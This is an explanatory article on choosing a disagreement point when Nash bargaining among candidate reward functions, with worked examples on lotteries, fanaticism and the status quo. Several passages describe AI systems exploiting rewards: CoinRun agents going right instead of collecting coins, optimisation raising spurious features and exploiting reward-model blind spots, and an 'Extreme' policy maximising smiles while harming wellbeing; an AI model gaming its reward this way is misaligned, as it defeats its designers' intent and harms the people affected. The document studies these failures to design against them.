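# Choosing the disagreement point when bargaining among candidate reward functions

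## Why candidate reward functions are made to bargain

A reward function is a rule that scores an AI system's behaviour, and training adjusts the system to raise that score. Different reward functions can fit everything a system met in training and still conflict when its circumstances change. One proposal for choosing what the system should do then comes from bargaining theory, the part of economics and game theory that studies how parties with different interests reach a deal. It treats each reward function as a party and selects the behaviour that does best on a formula the mathematician John Nash published in 1950. The formula requires a disagreement point, which lists the value each party gets if there is no deal. This point is usually set by circumstances when people bargain, but a designer has to choose it for reward functions because nothing else determines it.

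### Where the candidates come from

Stuart Armstrong, a former researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, illustrates the problem in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022). He imagines an AI system that earns reward from pictures of people. In the training pictures, every smiling face has the word "happy" written on it and every unsmiling face has the word "sad", so the system doesn't need to distinguish the expression from the word. Then it gains the ability to change the text, and unsmiling faces marked "happy" start to appear. A reward for smiling faces and a reward for the word "happy" both fit the training pictures perfectly, so those pictures can't determine which reward is right.

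Armstrong calls this model splintering, which happens when the features on which someone built a goal stop occurring together. Reward splintering occurs when this leaves a reward function without a single meaning. It has happened to agents in CoinRun, a simple platform game. In training, the coin was at the far right of every level. When the coin was elsewhere, the agents ignored it and kept going right. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same score throughout training, and the agents had learned to go right, though their designers meant them to get the coin.

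In Armstrong's remedy, the system first detects the split and generates the possible readings of its reward. Each reading is a candidate reward function, or candidate for short. A candidate only scores what the system might do. The system assigns each candidate a credence, which is the probability that it is the intended reward function.

The number of candidates is partly a matter of judgement. Armstrong mentions a task in which a program sorts images of two stacked zeros from images of two stacked ones. A person sees two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but every curve of every digit could also be used to sort the images, which gives hundreds of features. Which of them should count as candidates depends on which ones would sort the images differently in the data the system receives later.

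### Two simple rules and what they choose

Suppose designers trained a system to make its users happy, and two candidate reward functions remain. R1 counts measured smiles, R2 tracks wellbeing, and each has credence 1/2. The system can follow one of four policies, which are complete rules for how it acts. Idle does nothing, Current is the policy already in place, Modest improves on Current a little, and Extreme produces smiles on a huge scale in ways that leave people worse off.

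| Policy | R1 (measured smiles) | R2 (wellbeing) | Expected reward | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Current | 6 | 9 | 7.5 | 6 |
| Modest | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Extreme | 1000 | -100 | 450 | -100 |

A lottery, such as a coin toss between Modest and Extreme, also counts as a policy. Its score is the average of its possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. Modest scores higher than Current and Idle in both candidates' columns, so those two policies are dominated. The Pareto frontier is the set of policies that can't be improved for one candidate without a loss to another. Here it consists of Modest, Extreme and the lotteries between them.

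The most familiar rule for acting under uncertainty is to multiply each option's score under each reward function by the credence in that function, add the results, and pick the option with the highest total. Under this rule Extreme wins by 450 to 10, and it would still win if the credence in R1 fell to 11 per cent.

If the designers meant wellbeing, this is a Goodhart effect, in which strongly optimising an imperfect measure raises the measure but sets back the intended goal. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models the mechanism with a learned reward r = αq + (1 − α)s, where q is real acceptability, s is a spurious feature that people's recorded preferences happened to favour, and α, between 0 and 1, measures how well the reward is aligned. If q and s are related differently in use than they were in the training data, optimising r can increase s without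 increasing q. In a two-point example from the same paper, training on human feedback lowers the true rate of acceptable outputs even though the reward looked predictive beforehand.

Optimising a policy against a learned reward pushes the policy into regions where people supplied few labels, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, and the reward may extrapolate wrongly there. Keeping several reward models instead of one helps, but *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that such ensembles still leave blind spots that a policy can exploit.

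Another weakness of the expected-reward rule is that the total of 450 depends on the units, and nobody knows how many smiles equal one point of wellbeing. Multiplying every R2 score by ten doesn't change what R2 favours, but it changes the totals to 0 for Extreme and 55 for Modest. The rule's choice switches from Extreme to Modest at a factor of nine.

A cautious designer might instead maximise the lowest score any candidate gives. This rule picks Modest, whose lowest score is 10, and it looks sensible until the list of candidates grows. Add a third candidate with a credence of one in a million that scores Idle at 0 and everything else at -1. The rule now picks Idle. This is over-conservatism, the failure in which a system forgoes clearly good actions because some candidate might object. (The minimum also depends on where each candidate's zero lies.)

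Armstrong made this objection in a 2021 post, *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*. He considers a long list of things that might be necessary for the world to have any value, such as the existence of conscious minds. If only one item in a trillion trillion is really necessary, losing any one item is a tiny risk under a credence-weighted average, but the minimum rule counts every item as necessary. Once a single item is lost, an agent following the minimum rule would give up nearly all the remaining value for an infinitesimal chance of getting that item back. Armstrong concludes that any good reason for caution should be included in the average as another trade-off. He allows that the cruder minimum rule might be safer in practice if people are bad at writing down their trade-offs.

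*Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* replies to Armstrong's earlier claims by arguing that averaging over uncertain objectives does not fully remove Goodhart effects, and its author withdraws an earlier statement to the contrary. The table partly supports this reply, since an average that included the right candidates, at equal credence, still chose Extreme.

### When a one-sided outcome does harm

A lopsided result is not necessarily a mistake. In *When Goodharting is optimal*, Armstrong (2019) describes a robot that can move one square left or right each turn, or stay put. One candidate reward function gives a reward of 1 for every turn on the left square, and the other gives 1 for every turn on the right square. The credences are 50.1 and 49.9 per cent respectively. To maximise expected reward, the robot goes to the left square and stays there, so a difference of 0.2 percentage points makes the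 second candidate irrelevant.

Yet someone who cared only about the right square would have accepted this rule before learning which candidate was more probable, and would object to going left only afterwards. In advance, the rule offers an even chance of getting every turn, which averages one turn in two. Sharing the time by moving back and forth gives each candidate only one turn in four, because a cycle of left, centre, right, centre spends half its turns on the square in between.

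Armstrong argues that Extreme looks so much worse than going left because people know things about their real goals that the robot example leaves out. He sets out the conditions under which a one-sided outcome does harm. One is that the system follows only the most probable candidate. For the robot, this amounts to maximising the weighted sum, but in general it does not.

Another condition is that the intended reward has too low a credence or is missing from the list. Learning methods that favour simple explanations will give it low credence if it is complicated. Armstrong thinks this condition is the hardest to rule out, and no way of combining candidates can fix it, since a missing candidate has no score to combine.

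Harm also follows when the intended reward is hard to increase and some rival is easy to increase. The system then puts its effort into whichever candidate can reach enormous values, much as the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who overestimated the prize. This is the problem with Extreme. Armstrong proposes rescaling the candidates, though he admits that every standard way of doing so introduces small distortions. If R1 and R2 are rescaled so that each runs from 0 to 1 over the four policies, Modest narrowly beats Extreme, with an average of 0.505 against 0.5. Raising the credence in R1 from 50 to 51 per cent puts Extreme back in front.

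The last condition concerns diminishing returns. A world with twice the friendship and no fun is worse than one with both, and a linear reward function doesn't capture this. Armstrong changes the robot's rewards so that a turn on a square where it has already spent n turns gives a reward of 1/(log(n) + 1), which declines very slowly. With any discount on future turns and any credences above zero, the best policy now keeps returning to both squares forever.

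Armstrong then asks what happens when the candidates can trade. If the robot has an extra square that gives the left candidate 0.7 and the right candidate 0.5, its expected reward there is about 0.60 a turn, against 0.501 on the left square, so it settles on the shared square and both candidates gain. If that square instead gives them 1.5 and -0.1, the robot still settles there, but the right candidate loses. Armstrong connects the difference to the shape of the Pareto frontier. Small errors in the credences shift the outcome slightly on a rounded frontier, but on a flat one, such as the straight line between Modest and Extreme, they can move it from one end to the other.

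When readers questioned these examples, Armstrong replied that whether a trade counts as positive-sum depends on the default outcome it is compared with. Adding a fixed bonus to everyone's score can turn a losing trade into a winning one. His own default was that nobody tries to raise or lower either reward, and he conceded that defaults are tricky and often subjective. The disagreement point in bargaining is a default of this kind.

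All of this assumes that the robot cannot find out which candidate is right. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, commented under the post that a system able to learn more should almost never settle for optimising its current best guess, and Armstrong agreed. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), for example, a robot uses a diagnosis of which features its training left unclear to choose its questions, and it tells the person why it is asking. It recovered the true reward faster than standard methods in simulation and in a user study, on tabletop tasks with a small set of features. Bargaining is for the uncertainty that remains when the robot has run out of questions or asking more is not worthwhile.

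### The Nash product

In the AXRP interview, Armstrong suggests being conservative across the readings of a reward, for example by summing the logarithms of the candidates' scores. A logarithm rises slowly at high scores and falls steeply as a score nears zero, so a thousandfold gain in smiles cannot easily make up for a collapse in wellbeing. He calls this a placeholder more than a full method. Summing logarithms works for candidates that merely compete, such as one that counts paperclips and one that values human flourishing, because a large world has room for plenty of both. It fails when one candidate rewards something another penalises, such as suffering.

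Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the scores, and that brings Armstrong's placeholder very close to Nash's formula. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, worked out the version that takes account of credences. Their subject is a person who is unsure which moral theory is true, so applying it to reward functions is an inference. It is a fairly safe one, since a moral theory in their model is a numerical score over the available actions. In words: take each candidate's gain over its disagreement value, raise that gain to the power of the candidate's credence, multiply the results together, and choose the policy with the largest product. In symbols, the Nash bargaining solution is the policy π that maximises

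$$\prod_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(R_i(\pi)-d_i\bigr)^{p_i}$$

where R_i(π) is candidate i's expected score for the policy, d_i is its disagreement value and p_i is its credence. Only policies that leave every candidate at or above its disagreement value are eligible. Armstrong's sum of logarithms is the special case with equal credences and every d_i set to zero. Measured from Idle, and leaving lotteries aside, the formula picks Modest.

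Designers like this formula first of all because it needs no common unit. Multiplying all of R2's scores by ten, including its disagreement value, multiplies every product by the same factor, so the winner doesn't change. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, make the same point about moral theories and add that the formula protects against fanaticism, in which a theory with a tiny credence determines the choice because the stakes it assigns are astronomical. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, however, find the formula more resistant to fanaticism than expected value but not immune, because with a badly placed disagreement point an improbable theory can still determine the choice.

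The formula also favours compromise. Kaczmarek and colleagues compare a deal that gives two equal parties gains of 4 and 4 with one that gives them 2 and 6. Both deals total 8, but their products are 16 and 12, so the formula selects the even one. A deeper justification is Nash's proof that, for parties of equal standing, maximising the product is the only rule that meets four conditions: rescaling a party's scores does not change the choice, no available option dominates the chosen one, parties in identical positions get identical results, and removing an option that the rule would not have chosen does not change the choice. Using credences as exponents relaxes the equal treatment of parties, because some candidates are more probable than others.

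Bargaining also has the smaller advantage that the product does not change if a designer lists the same candidate twice and divides its credence between the copies. This matters more for reward functions than for moral theories because the number of candidates can be arbitrary, as in Armstrong's stacked digits.

However, the formula depends only on expected scores, so it ranks splitting a budget between two charities equal to tossing a coin to decide which one gets the whole sum. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count this against it. This should also worry a designer, because a small gamble on disaster can count as a compromise when R2's expected score stays above zero, as it does for any chance of Extreme below one in eleven.

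Partly for this reason, their 2019 draft leaned towards a rival method, which maximises expected value after rescaling each theory to the same spread. The journal version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), says that which of the two is better is an open question. Kaczmarek and colleagues favour bargaining, with their own disagreement point.

### Why "no deal" has no natural meaning

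When a union and an employer fail to agree, there is a strike, and both sides can estimate how they would fare in it. That estimate is their disagreement point. Neither side will accept a deal that leaves it worse off than the strike would, and the side with less to gain from a settlement can hold out for better terms.

Candidate reward functions take no actions, so they cannot strike or walk away from negotiations as human bargainers can. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say that bargaining among moral theories is only metaphorical, and that no obvious empirical fact settles what would happen without agreement. They advise picking whichever disagreement point makes the resulting choices satisfactory. This leaves the designer with a good deal of work, since the formula's result depends heavily on that point.

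Replacing Nash's product with another bargaining solution does not remove the need to choose a disagreement point. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), which connects game theory with reinforcement learning, describes a bargaining problem as optimising several objectives with a reference point, which here is the disagreement point. Two well-known alternatives measure gains from the same point as Nash's product. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution equalises the parties' gains as fractions of the largest gain each could obtain, and the egalitarian solution maximises the smallest gain.

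Kaczmarek and colleagues define the disagreement point by dividing up property. Each moral theory receives a share of the person's resources in proportion to the person's credence in it, and if the theories reach no deal, each share is used as its theory recommends. This suits a charity budget. It applies to an AI system only where the system's resources can be divided in the same way, and a choice between Modest and Extreme can't be.

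A system choosing among whole policies has four main options for the disagreement point. The status-quo point uses the scores of the policy or situation already in place, which in the worked example are Current's (6, 9). The inaction point uses the scores that follow if the system does nothing, (0, 0). The worst-case point, which Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call the anti-utopia point, gives each candidate its lowest score over a stated set of policies, or (0, -100) if the set includes all four. The random-dictator point uses the expected scores from drawing one candidate, with probability equal to its credence, and following its favourite policy. In the example, Extreme and Modest are equally likely to be chosen, so the expected scores are (505, -45).

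## Setting up the bargain and calculating its result

To run the bargain, a designer needs a list of policies, a table of scores, the credences and a disagreement point. The calculation has six steps.

1. List the policies the system could follow.
2. Score every policy under every candidate.
3. Decide whether lotteries over the listed policies count as policies too.
4. Fix the disagreement point d, with one value for each candidate in that candidate's own units.
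5. Discard every policy that leaves any candidate below its disagreement value.
6. Among the policies that remain, choose the one with the largest Nash product.

Economists set up negotiations between people similarly. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, gives the example of a country that is joining the European Union and negotiating its tariff on EU goods. The analyst lists the possible tariffs, works out what happens if the talks fail (the old tariff stays and the country does not join), and estimates how each side values every outcome. The designer's task differs at step 4, where there is no failure of talks to investigate.

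Kıbrıs points out that in real negotiations an agreement needs everyone's consent, so any one party can bring about disagreement alone. Step 5 carries this over to reward functions by giving each candidate a veto, so a candidate with a credence of one in a million can rule out as many policies as a candidate with a credence of one half.

*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) also assumes that the set of available scores is bounded and convex. Convex means that if two pairs of scores are available, so is every point on the straight line between them. Nash met this condition by letting the parties agree to lotteries. At least one policy must also improve on d for every candidate. Otherwise, every eligible policy has a product of zero, or no policy is eligible. The point d need not match the scores of any real policy.

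Designers can easily fix d without noticing. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* remarks that they usually leave this fallback value implicit. Armstrong's sum of logarithms, for instance, implicitly sets d to zero for every candidate.

### A formula for the worked example

Idle and Current are dominated, so with lotteries allowed the choice comes down to how much probability q to put on Extreme, with the rest on Modest. R1's expected score is then 10 + 990q and R2's is 10 − 110q. If d = (a, b) and the credences are p1 and p2, the designer maximises

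$$(10+990q-a)^{p_1}\,(10-110q-b)^{p_2}$$

Taking logarithms and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{990\,p_1}{10+990q-a}=\frac{110\,p_2}{10-110q-b}$$

The left side is the percentage by which R1's gain grows as q rises, weighted by R1's credence. The right side is the percentage by which R2's gain shrinks, weighted by R2's. Since the credences add up to 1, the solution is

$$q=\frac{p_1(10-b)}{110}-\frac{p_2(10-a)}{990}$$

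If this comes out below 0 the best policy is Modest, and if it comes out above 1 the best policy is Extreme.

R2 gains 10 − b from Modest and loses 110 if Extreme replaces it, so a (10 − b)/110 chance of Extreme would use up R2's entire gain. No eligible lottery can exceed this ceiling. R1 gains 10 − a from Modest and another 990 if Extreme replaces it, so the smallest chance of Extreme that keeps R1 at its disagreement value is (a − 10)/990. When Modest already satisfies R1, this floor is negative and has no effect at step 5. The solution's chance of Extreme is an average of the ceiling and the floor, with weight p1 on the ceiling and p2 on the floor.

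With equal credences and d = (a, b) = (0, 0), the ceiling is 1/11 and the floor is −1/99. The chance of Extreme, q, is their midpoint, 4/99 or about 4 per cent, which gives expected scores of 50 for R1 and 5.6 for R2. Raising b by one point lowers q by 0.45 percentage points, while raising a by one point increases it by only 0.05 percentage points.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt proved the general version of this result for any two moral theories that disagree about two options. Their Proposition 1 shows that if each theory's disagreement value is its score for the option it ranks lower, the Nash solution is a lottery that gives each theory's favourite a probability equal to the credence in that theory. In the worked example, d = (10, −100) and the formula reduces to q = p1, which does not depend on how much either candidate stands to gain or lose.

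Their Proposition 3 covers every other disagreement point. The straight line through the two options is extended, in both directions if necessary, until one end gives the first theory exactly its disagreement value and the other end does the same for the second theory. The two ends are then averaged, with each weighted by the credence in the theory that prefers it. If the averaged point lies between the two options, it is the solution; otherwise, the solution is the option nearer to it. The proof uses a lemma that the Nash product rises steadily towards the averaged point from either side.

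The solution has a similar geometric description with more candidates when the frontier is smooth. In *Bargaining powers, a surface of weights, and implementation of the Nash bargaining solution*, Matveenko measures scores from d and finds where the flat surface touching the frontier at the solution crosses each candidate's axis. The solution is the average of those crossing points, weighted by bargaining power, which is credence here. With three equally probable candidates, the crossing points form a triangle, and the solution is where its medians meet.

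### What Nash's four conditions settle

The argument for using a product depends on the four conditions described earlier, which Kıbrıs calls, in the same order, scale invariance, Pareto optimality, symmetry and contraction independence.

Nash's proof for two parties starts by shifting the scores so that d is (0, 0) and rescaling them so that the point with the largest product is (1, 1). No available point can then have scores that add up to more than 2, because mixing a little of it with (1, 1) would produce a product above 1. So the available set fits inside a large symmetric square with one edge on the line where the scores add up to 2. If everything in that square were available, symmetry and Pareto optimality would require the rule to choose (1, 1). Shrinking the square to the actual set removes only options the rule did not choose, so by contraction independence the rule still chooses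 (1, 1).

Unequal credences rule out symmetry, and Kıbrıs reports that the rules satisfying the other three conditions are exactly the weighted Nash products. Those conditions don't determine the weights. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt add the step of using credences as weights, and the best support for this is that duplicate candidates then make no difference. All four conditions take d as given, so they don't determine where it should be.

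Contraction independence is the most disputed of the four conditions. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt mention an old objection that the best result a party could have hoped for may reasonably affect the bargain, even if nobody would have chosen that result. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution drops contraction independence for this reason.

Scale invariance matters most in practice, and it is easy to misapply. Adding a constant to a candidate's scores or changing their units doesn't affect the bargain, provided the disagreement value changes in the same way. If R2's scores rise by 50, b must also rise by 50 to keep every gain the same. Leaving b at 0 has the same effect as lowering it to −50 with the original scores, which in the example above raises the chance of Extreme from 4 per cent to 27. Software that recentres rewards during training could make this mistake without anyone intending to move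 the disagreement point.

Bending a candidate's scale can change the result of the bargain, unlike stretching or shifting it. Suppose two equally probable candidates divide a fixed budget, each scores its own share, and both get nothing without a deal. They get half each. If the second candidate instead scores the square root of its share, the first gets two thirds, as *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* calculates for two people dividing a pie. A candidate with diminishing returns therefore does worse against one without them, even when both rank the divisions as before.

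So the scores have to be meaningful when averaged over lotteries, and a candidate that only ranks policies from best to worst doesn't supply enough information. Kıbrıs cites Lloyd Shapley's result that, with two parties and infinitely many options, the only rules that depend on rankings alone either always select disagreement or let one party dictate the outcome.

### How the disagreement point sets an exchange rate

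The Nash product can be calculated without a common unit for smiles and wellbeing, but the resulting bargain still implies an exchange rate between them, which partly depends on the disagreement point.

Write u* for the candidates' scores under the winning policy, and suppose the designer mixes in a tiny probability of some other policy with scores u. The logarithm of the Nash product changes at the rate

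$$\sum_i \frac{p_i}{u_i^*-d_i}\,(u_i-u_i^*)$$

This rate can't be positive, or the mixture would have beaten the winner. It follows that u* also maximises an ordinary weighted sum of scores, in which candidate i has the weight

$$w_i=\frac{p_i}{u_i^*-d_i}$$

This is the candidate's credence divided by its gain. Matveenko proves the same relation for smooth frontiers.

In the lottery with a 4 per cent chance of Extreme, the gains are 50 and 5.56, so the weights are 0.01 and 0.09. One point of wellbeing therefore counts as much as nine smiles. Moving from Modest to Extreme trades smiles against wellbeing at the same rate (990 against 110), as it must when the solution lies partway along a straight frontier. The weights result from the bargain but can't replace it, because they give every lottery between Modest and Extreme the same weighted total and so don't single out the one with a 4 per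 cent chance.

If a designer raises a candidate's disagreement value, that candidate's gain from the current policy shrinks, so the formula gives it more weight and the solution moves towards policies that score better for it. Thomson (1987), in *Monotonicity of bargaining solutions with respect to the disagreement point*, found that the best-known bargaining solutions all move this way when the other parties' disagreement values stay fixed.

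With two candidates, anything one gains along the Pareto frontier comes at the other's expense, but with three or more, it is harder to predict how raising one candidate's disagreement value will affect the rest. If two candidates favour the same policies, raising the disagreement value of one will help both. The Nash solution meets stronger versions of Thomson's condition only for some bargaining problems, which *On the sensitivity matrix of the Nash bargaining solution* (2007) identifies. A designer who adjusts one disagreement value should therefore recompute the whole result.

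If candidate i's disagreement value is −Mc_i, where c_i is a positive constant, then as M grows without limit, the differences between policies become tiny compared with the gains, which are all close to Mc_i. The relative weights approach p_i/c_i, whatever the policy, so the Nash rule approaches a fixed weighted sum. If all the disagreement values fall at the same pace, this sum is the expected-reward rule, which chose Extreme.

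In the worked example, this happens at finite values. With equal credences and the same disagreement value for both reward functions, the solution is Extreme with certainty once that value is −237.5 or lower. But if R1's value falls ten times as fast as R2's, the bargain selects Modest with certainty from (−800, −80) onwards. A very low disagreement point therefore brings back the problem of units, because someone has to choose the ratio between the two values, which acts as an exchange rate.

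### When an improbable candidate wins outright

The same arithmetic shows how a candidate with a tiny credence can take over. Call the probable candidate H and the improbable one L. H prefers option x, L prefers option y, and the only other policies are lotteries between them. Start with y for certain and move a small probability to x. The logarithm of the product changes at the rate

$$p_H\,\frac{u_H(x)-u_H(y)}{u_H(y)-d_H}-p_L\,\frac{u_L(y)-u_L(x)}{u_L(y)-d_L}$$

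The product has a single peak along the line between x and y, so y wins outright exactly when this rate is zero or negative. Rearranging gives the condition that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt list as their inequality (3):

$$\frac{p_L}{p_H}\;\ge\;\frac{u_H(x)-u_H(y)}{u_H(y)-d_H}\cdot\frac{u_L(y)-d_L}{u_L(y)-u_L(x)}$$

They write it as a strict inequality, but y also wins when the two sides are equal. The first fraction is what H loses by getting y instead of x, divided by what H gains from y over no deal. If H's disagreement value is extremely low, that fraction is close to zero, and a very small credence in L satisfies the condition. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt explain that H, the probable theory, has a very weak bargaining position because failing to reach a deal would be so bad for it.

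Suppose the credence in R1 is only 1 per cent, so that R2 is almost certainly the intended reward. With d = (0, −11,100), the two sides of the inequality are equal, and the bargain selects Extreme with certainty. Falling from 10 to −100 reduces R2's gain over −11,100 by just 1 per cent, so it has little effect in the formula. The designers get the outcome they were trying to avoid because the disagreement point uses −11,100, which is not the R2 value of any policy in the example.

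A high disagreement value for the improbable candidate can cause a similar problem through the veto. If a = 208, step 5 removes every lottery with less than a 20 per cent chance of Extreme, however small the credence in R1. Any lotteries remain only if b is −12 or lower. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think it unclear whether the real cases that make people worry about fanaticism meet their inequality, and they leave open whether fanaticism is always a mistake. A designer has more reason to worry, because a candidate that fits the training data by accident may also have a score that is easy to push to extremes.

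### When the disagreement point matters little

The straight frontier between Modest and Extreme is a hard case, because any change in d moves the solution along it until it reaches an end. A good compromise policy can make the bargain much more stable. In Example 4 of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, three options score (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1), and d is (0, 0). The Nash solution stays at (0.7, 0.7) for any credence in the first theory from 0.3 to 0.7.

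The frontier has a corner at (0.7, 0.7), the middle option, and every ratio of weights between 3 to 7 and 7 to 3 selects it. Changing the disagreement point d therefore doesn't affect the choice as long as the ratio stays in this range. With equal credences and the first theory's disagreement value at 0, the second theory's value can be anywhere from −0.93 to 0.4 without changing the choice. If the middle option were not available, raising the second theory's value across this range would lower the probability of the first option from 97 to 30 per cent.

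Time may therefore be better spent looking for policies that every plausible candidate rates highly than refining d. This holds only for policies that are good on the candidates' own scales. Modest is a poor compromise by this standard because its R1 score is 10, a hundredth of Extreme's.

### Whether to allow lotteries

With d = (0, 0), allowing lotteries changes the result of the worked example from Modest to a lottery that selects Extreme with a probability of about 1 in 25.

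The Nash product favours balance between the candidates' expected scores but ignores the risk within each candidate's score. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate this with two equally probable theories and two equally likely states of the world. One act scores 2 and 1 for the two theories in the first state, and 1 and 2 in the second. The other act scores 2 and 1 in both. The first act's expected score is 1.5 under each theory, while the second's expected scores are 2 and 1, so the first has the higher Nash product measured from zero, 1.5 against 1.41. Because only expected scores count, a policy that reliably scored 50 and 5.6 would rank no higher than the 4 per cent gamble on Extreme.

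Peitler (2023), in *Rational Bargaining*, raises a different objection. When an arbitrator must give one indivisible item to one of two people, the Nash solution is to toss a coin, which means strictly preferring the toss to either of its possible results. Standard expected utility theory rules this out, because a lottery can't be worth more than its best possible result. Peitler proposes requiring that anything a rule would choose without lotteries remain among its choices when lotteries become available. The Nash solution fails this test, and so does Modest's win in the worked example.

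Coin tosses appeal to people partly because they seem fair. Peitler argues that this appeal may reflect feelings about the procedure, the need to break ties, or protection against a biased arbitrator, and that a theory of what to choose should set all three aside. His argument is stronger for reward functions than for people, since a reward function assigns no value to having had a fair chance unless someone wrote that into it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider the defence that when many people each toss a coin, the overall result is close to an even split. This defence is weak if a single run of Extreme does lasting harm.

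Banning lotteries also has drawbacks. Suppose the only options score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4), with d at (0, 0). Without lotteries, maximizing the Nash product selects (0.4, 0.4), although a coin toss between the other two would give each candidate an expected score of 0.5. A small change in b can also switch the selected option. In the worked example with equal credences and a = 0, a rule without lotteries selects Modest when b is −101 and Extreme when b is −102. With lotteries allowed, the same change moves the chance of Extreme by less than half a percentage point.

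A third option is to keep lotteries but apply step 5 to every policy a lottery might select, as well as to the lottery's average. With b = 0, this would exclude Extreme from every lottery but still allow mixtures of harmless policies. This option departs from Nash's theory, and nobody appears to have tested it for reward functions. It is a reasonable precaution when some of the listed policies could do irreversible harm.

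### One bargain or many

An AI system makes many decisions, and the result depends on whether the candidates bargain over each one separately or over all of them at once. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show this in their Example 6. Jenny can either kill one person or let two die, and she can give a fixed sum either to local homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She divides her credence equally between two theories. Total utilitarianism gives great weight to reducing extinction risk and slightly favours killing the one. Commonsense morality gives great weight to not killing and slightly favours giving to the homeless. The scores for the four combinations are as follows, with total utilitarianism's first.

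| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | (10, −10) | (9, 9) |
| Support the homeless | (−9, −9) | (−10, 10) |

If Jenny treats the decisions separately, each is a choice between two options. With each theory's disagreement value set to its score for the option it ranks worse, Proposition 1 implies that she should toss a fair coin for each decision. If she treats them as one decision with d = (−10, −10), the Nash solution is to let two die and give the money to reducing extinction risk. This follows each theory's preference in the decision where that theory has more at stake. Each theory scores 9 under the single bargain, compared with an expected score of 0 from the two coin tosses.

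Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider this dependence a serious fault because nobody can model every decision of a lifetime as one choice, and any smaller grouping looks arbitrary. Expected-value methods avoid the problem as long as the theories agree that the decisions are separable, meaning that a theory's score for one decision doesn't depend on how another turns out.

For an AI system, the natural unit to bargain over is the whole policy. The designer can then apply the result using the weights p_i/(u_i* − d_i). These weights come from a bargain over complete policies, but they define an ordinary weighted sum, so the system can apply them to separable decisions one at a time. In Jenny's case both gains are 19, so the weights are equal. Applied to each decision alone, equal weights favour reducing extinction risk and letting two die, which matches the full bargain.

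The shortcut fails where the frontier is straight, as it is between Modest and Extreme, because the two policies then have the same weighted sum, which doesn't determine how often to follow each one. The shortcut also requires fixed weights, because a system that recalculated d and ran a new bargain at every decision would again be bargaining over each decision separately.

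## Using the status quo as the disagreement point

A task is usually already being done in some way before a new AI system takes it over. The values that the candidate reward functions assign to that existing arrangement make up the status-quo point. "The status quo" can mean the state of the world at the start, the policy now in use, or a model partway through training, and each gives a different disagreement point d.

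### What to measure

The starting state is the easiest version of the status quo to score. The designer calculates the reward each candidate would give if the world stayed exactly as it is for as long as the new policy will run. For a candidate that adds up a reward at every time step, d_i is its reward for the starting state multiplied by the number of steps. This requires knowing only the starting state, but it may be impossible to keep the world in that state. For example, batteries run down and patients get better or worse whatever the system does.

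The policy now in use might be that of a human operator, a person who demonstrated the task, or an earlier model. The disagreement value d_i is this policy's average score under candidate i, which the designer can estimate from logs or trial runs. If the candidates are weighted sums of the same features, such as travel time and distance driven on grass, the designer averages the features once and applies each candidate's weights to those averages, so adding another such candidate requires no new runs.

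During training, the status quo is the model with its current parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A candidate's gain is the improvement the next adjustment would bring. Leaving the parameters unchanged brings no improvement, so d is zero for every candidate. The status quo changes each time the parameters do.

The policy in use has the strongest case for being the disagreement point. People know how it behaves and have lived with its results. Because the system can go on following it, Step 5 leaves at least one eligible policy, provided that conditions haven't changed since someone measured the policy in use. The values of d also don't depend on the credences or on which other policies the designer listed.

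### The result in the worked example

In the worked example, Current scores (6, 9). With equal credences, the earlier formula for the chance of Extreme gives

$$q=\frac{\tfrac12(10-9)}{110}-\frac{\tfrac12(10-6)}{990}=\frac{1}{396}$$

This is about 0.25 per cent, a sixteenth of the chance under d = (0, 0). The expected scores are 12.5 for R1 and 9.72 for R2. Under R2, Modest scores 10 and Current scores 9, so the gain over the status quo is at most one point, and a 1 in 110 chance of Extreme would cancel it.

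That ceiling of 0.91 per cent applies for any nonzero credences. If the credence in R1 is 4/13 (about 31 per cent) or less, the bargain selects Modest with certainty. The expected-reward rule, by contrast, chose Extreme with certainty when the credence in R1 was only 11 per cent.

A 1 in 396 chance of disaster may still be too high. A company that ran the lottery separately in 396 deployments should expect one of them to follow Extreme. The procedure selects Modest if it excludes lotteries or applies step 5 to every policy that a lottery might select.

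Errors in measuring d also matter more when the status quo is close to the frontier. Recording Current's wellbeing score as 8.5 instead of 9 nearly doubles the chance of Extreme, to 0.48 per cent, while recording it as 9.5 reduces the chance to 0.03 per cent. A recorded score above 10 would rule out every policy, including Current. Scoring the old and new policies on the same trial situations reduces this risk, since much of the error then affects both in the same way.

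### When nothing beats the status quo for everyone

The bargain changes nothing if the status quo is already on the Pareto frontier. Suppose the system already follows Modest, Extreme, or a lottery between them, and let q₀ be its probability of selecting Extreme. Any lower probability is worse than the status quo under R1, and any higher one is worse under R2, so the ceiling and the floor in the formula both equal q₀. Their average is therefore q₀ for any credences above zero.

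If no candidate's score can rise above the status quo, the product of the candidates' gains is zero for every eligible policy, so the designer has to add a rule that the system keeps its existing policy. The product is also always zero when only one candidate's score cannot rise, even though the others could still gain. The designer can then hold that candidate's score at its disagreement value and bargain among the rest.

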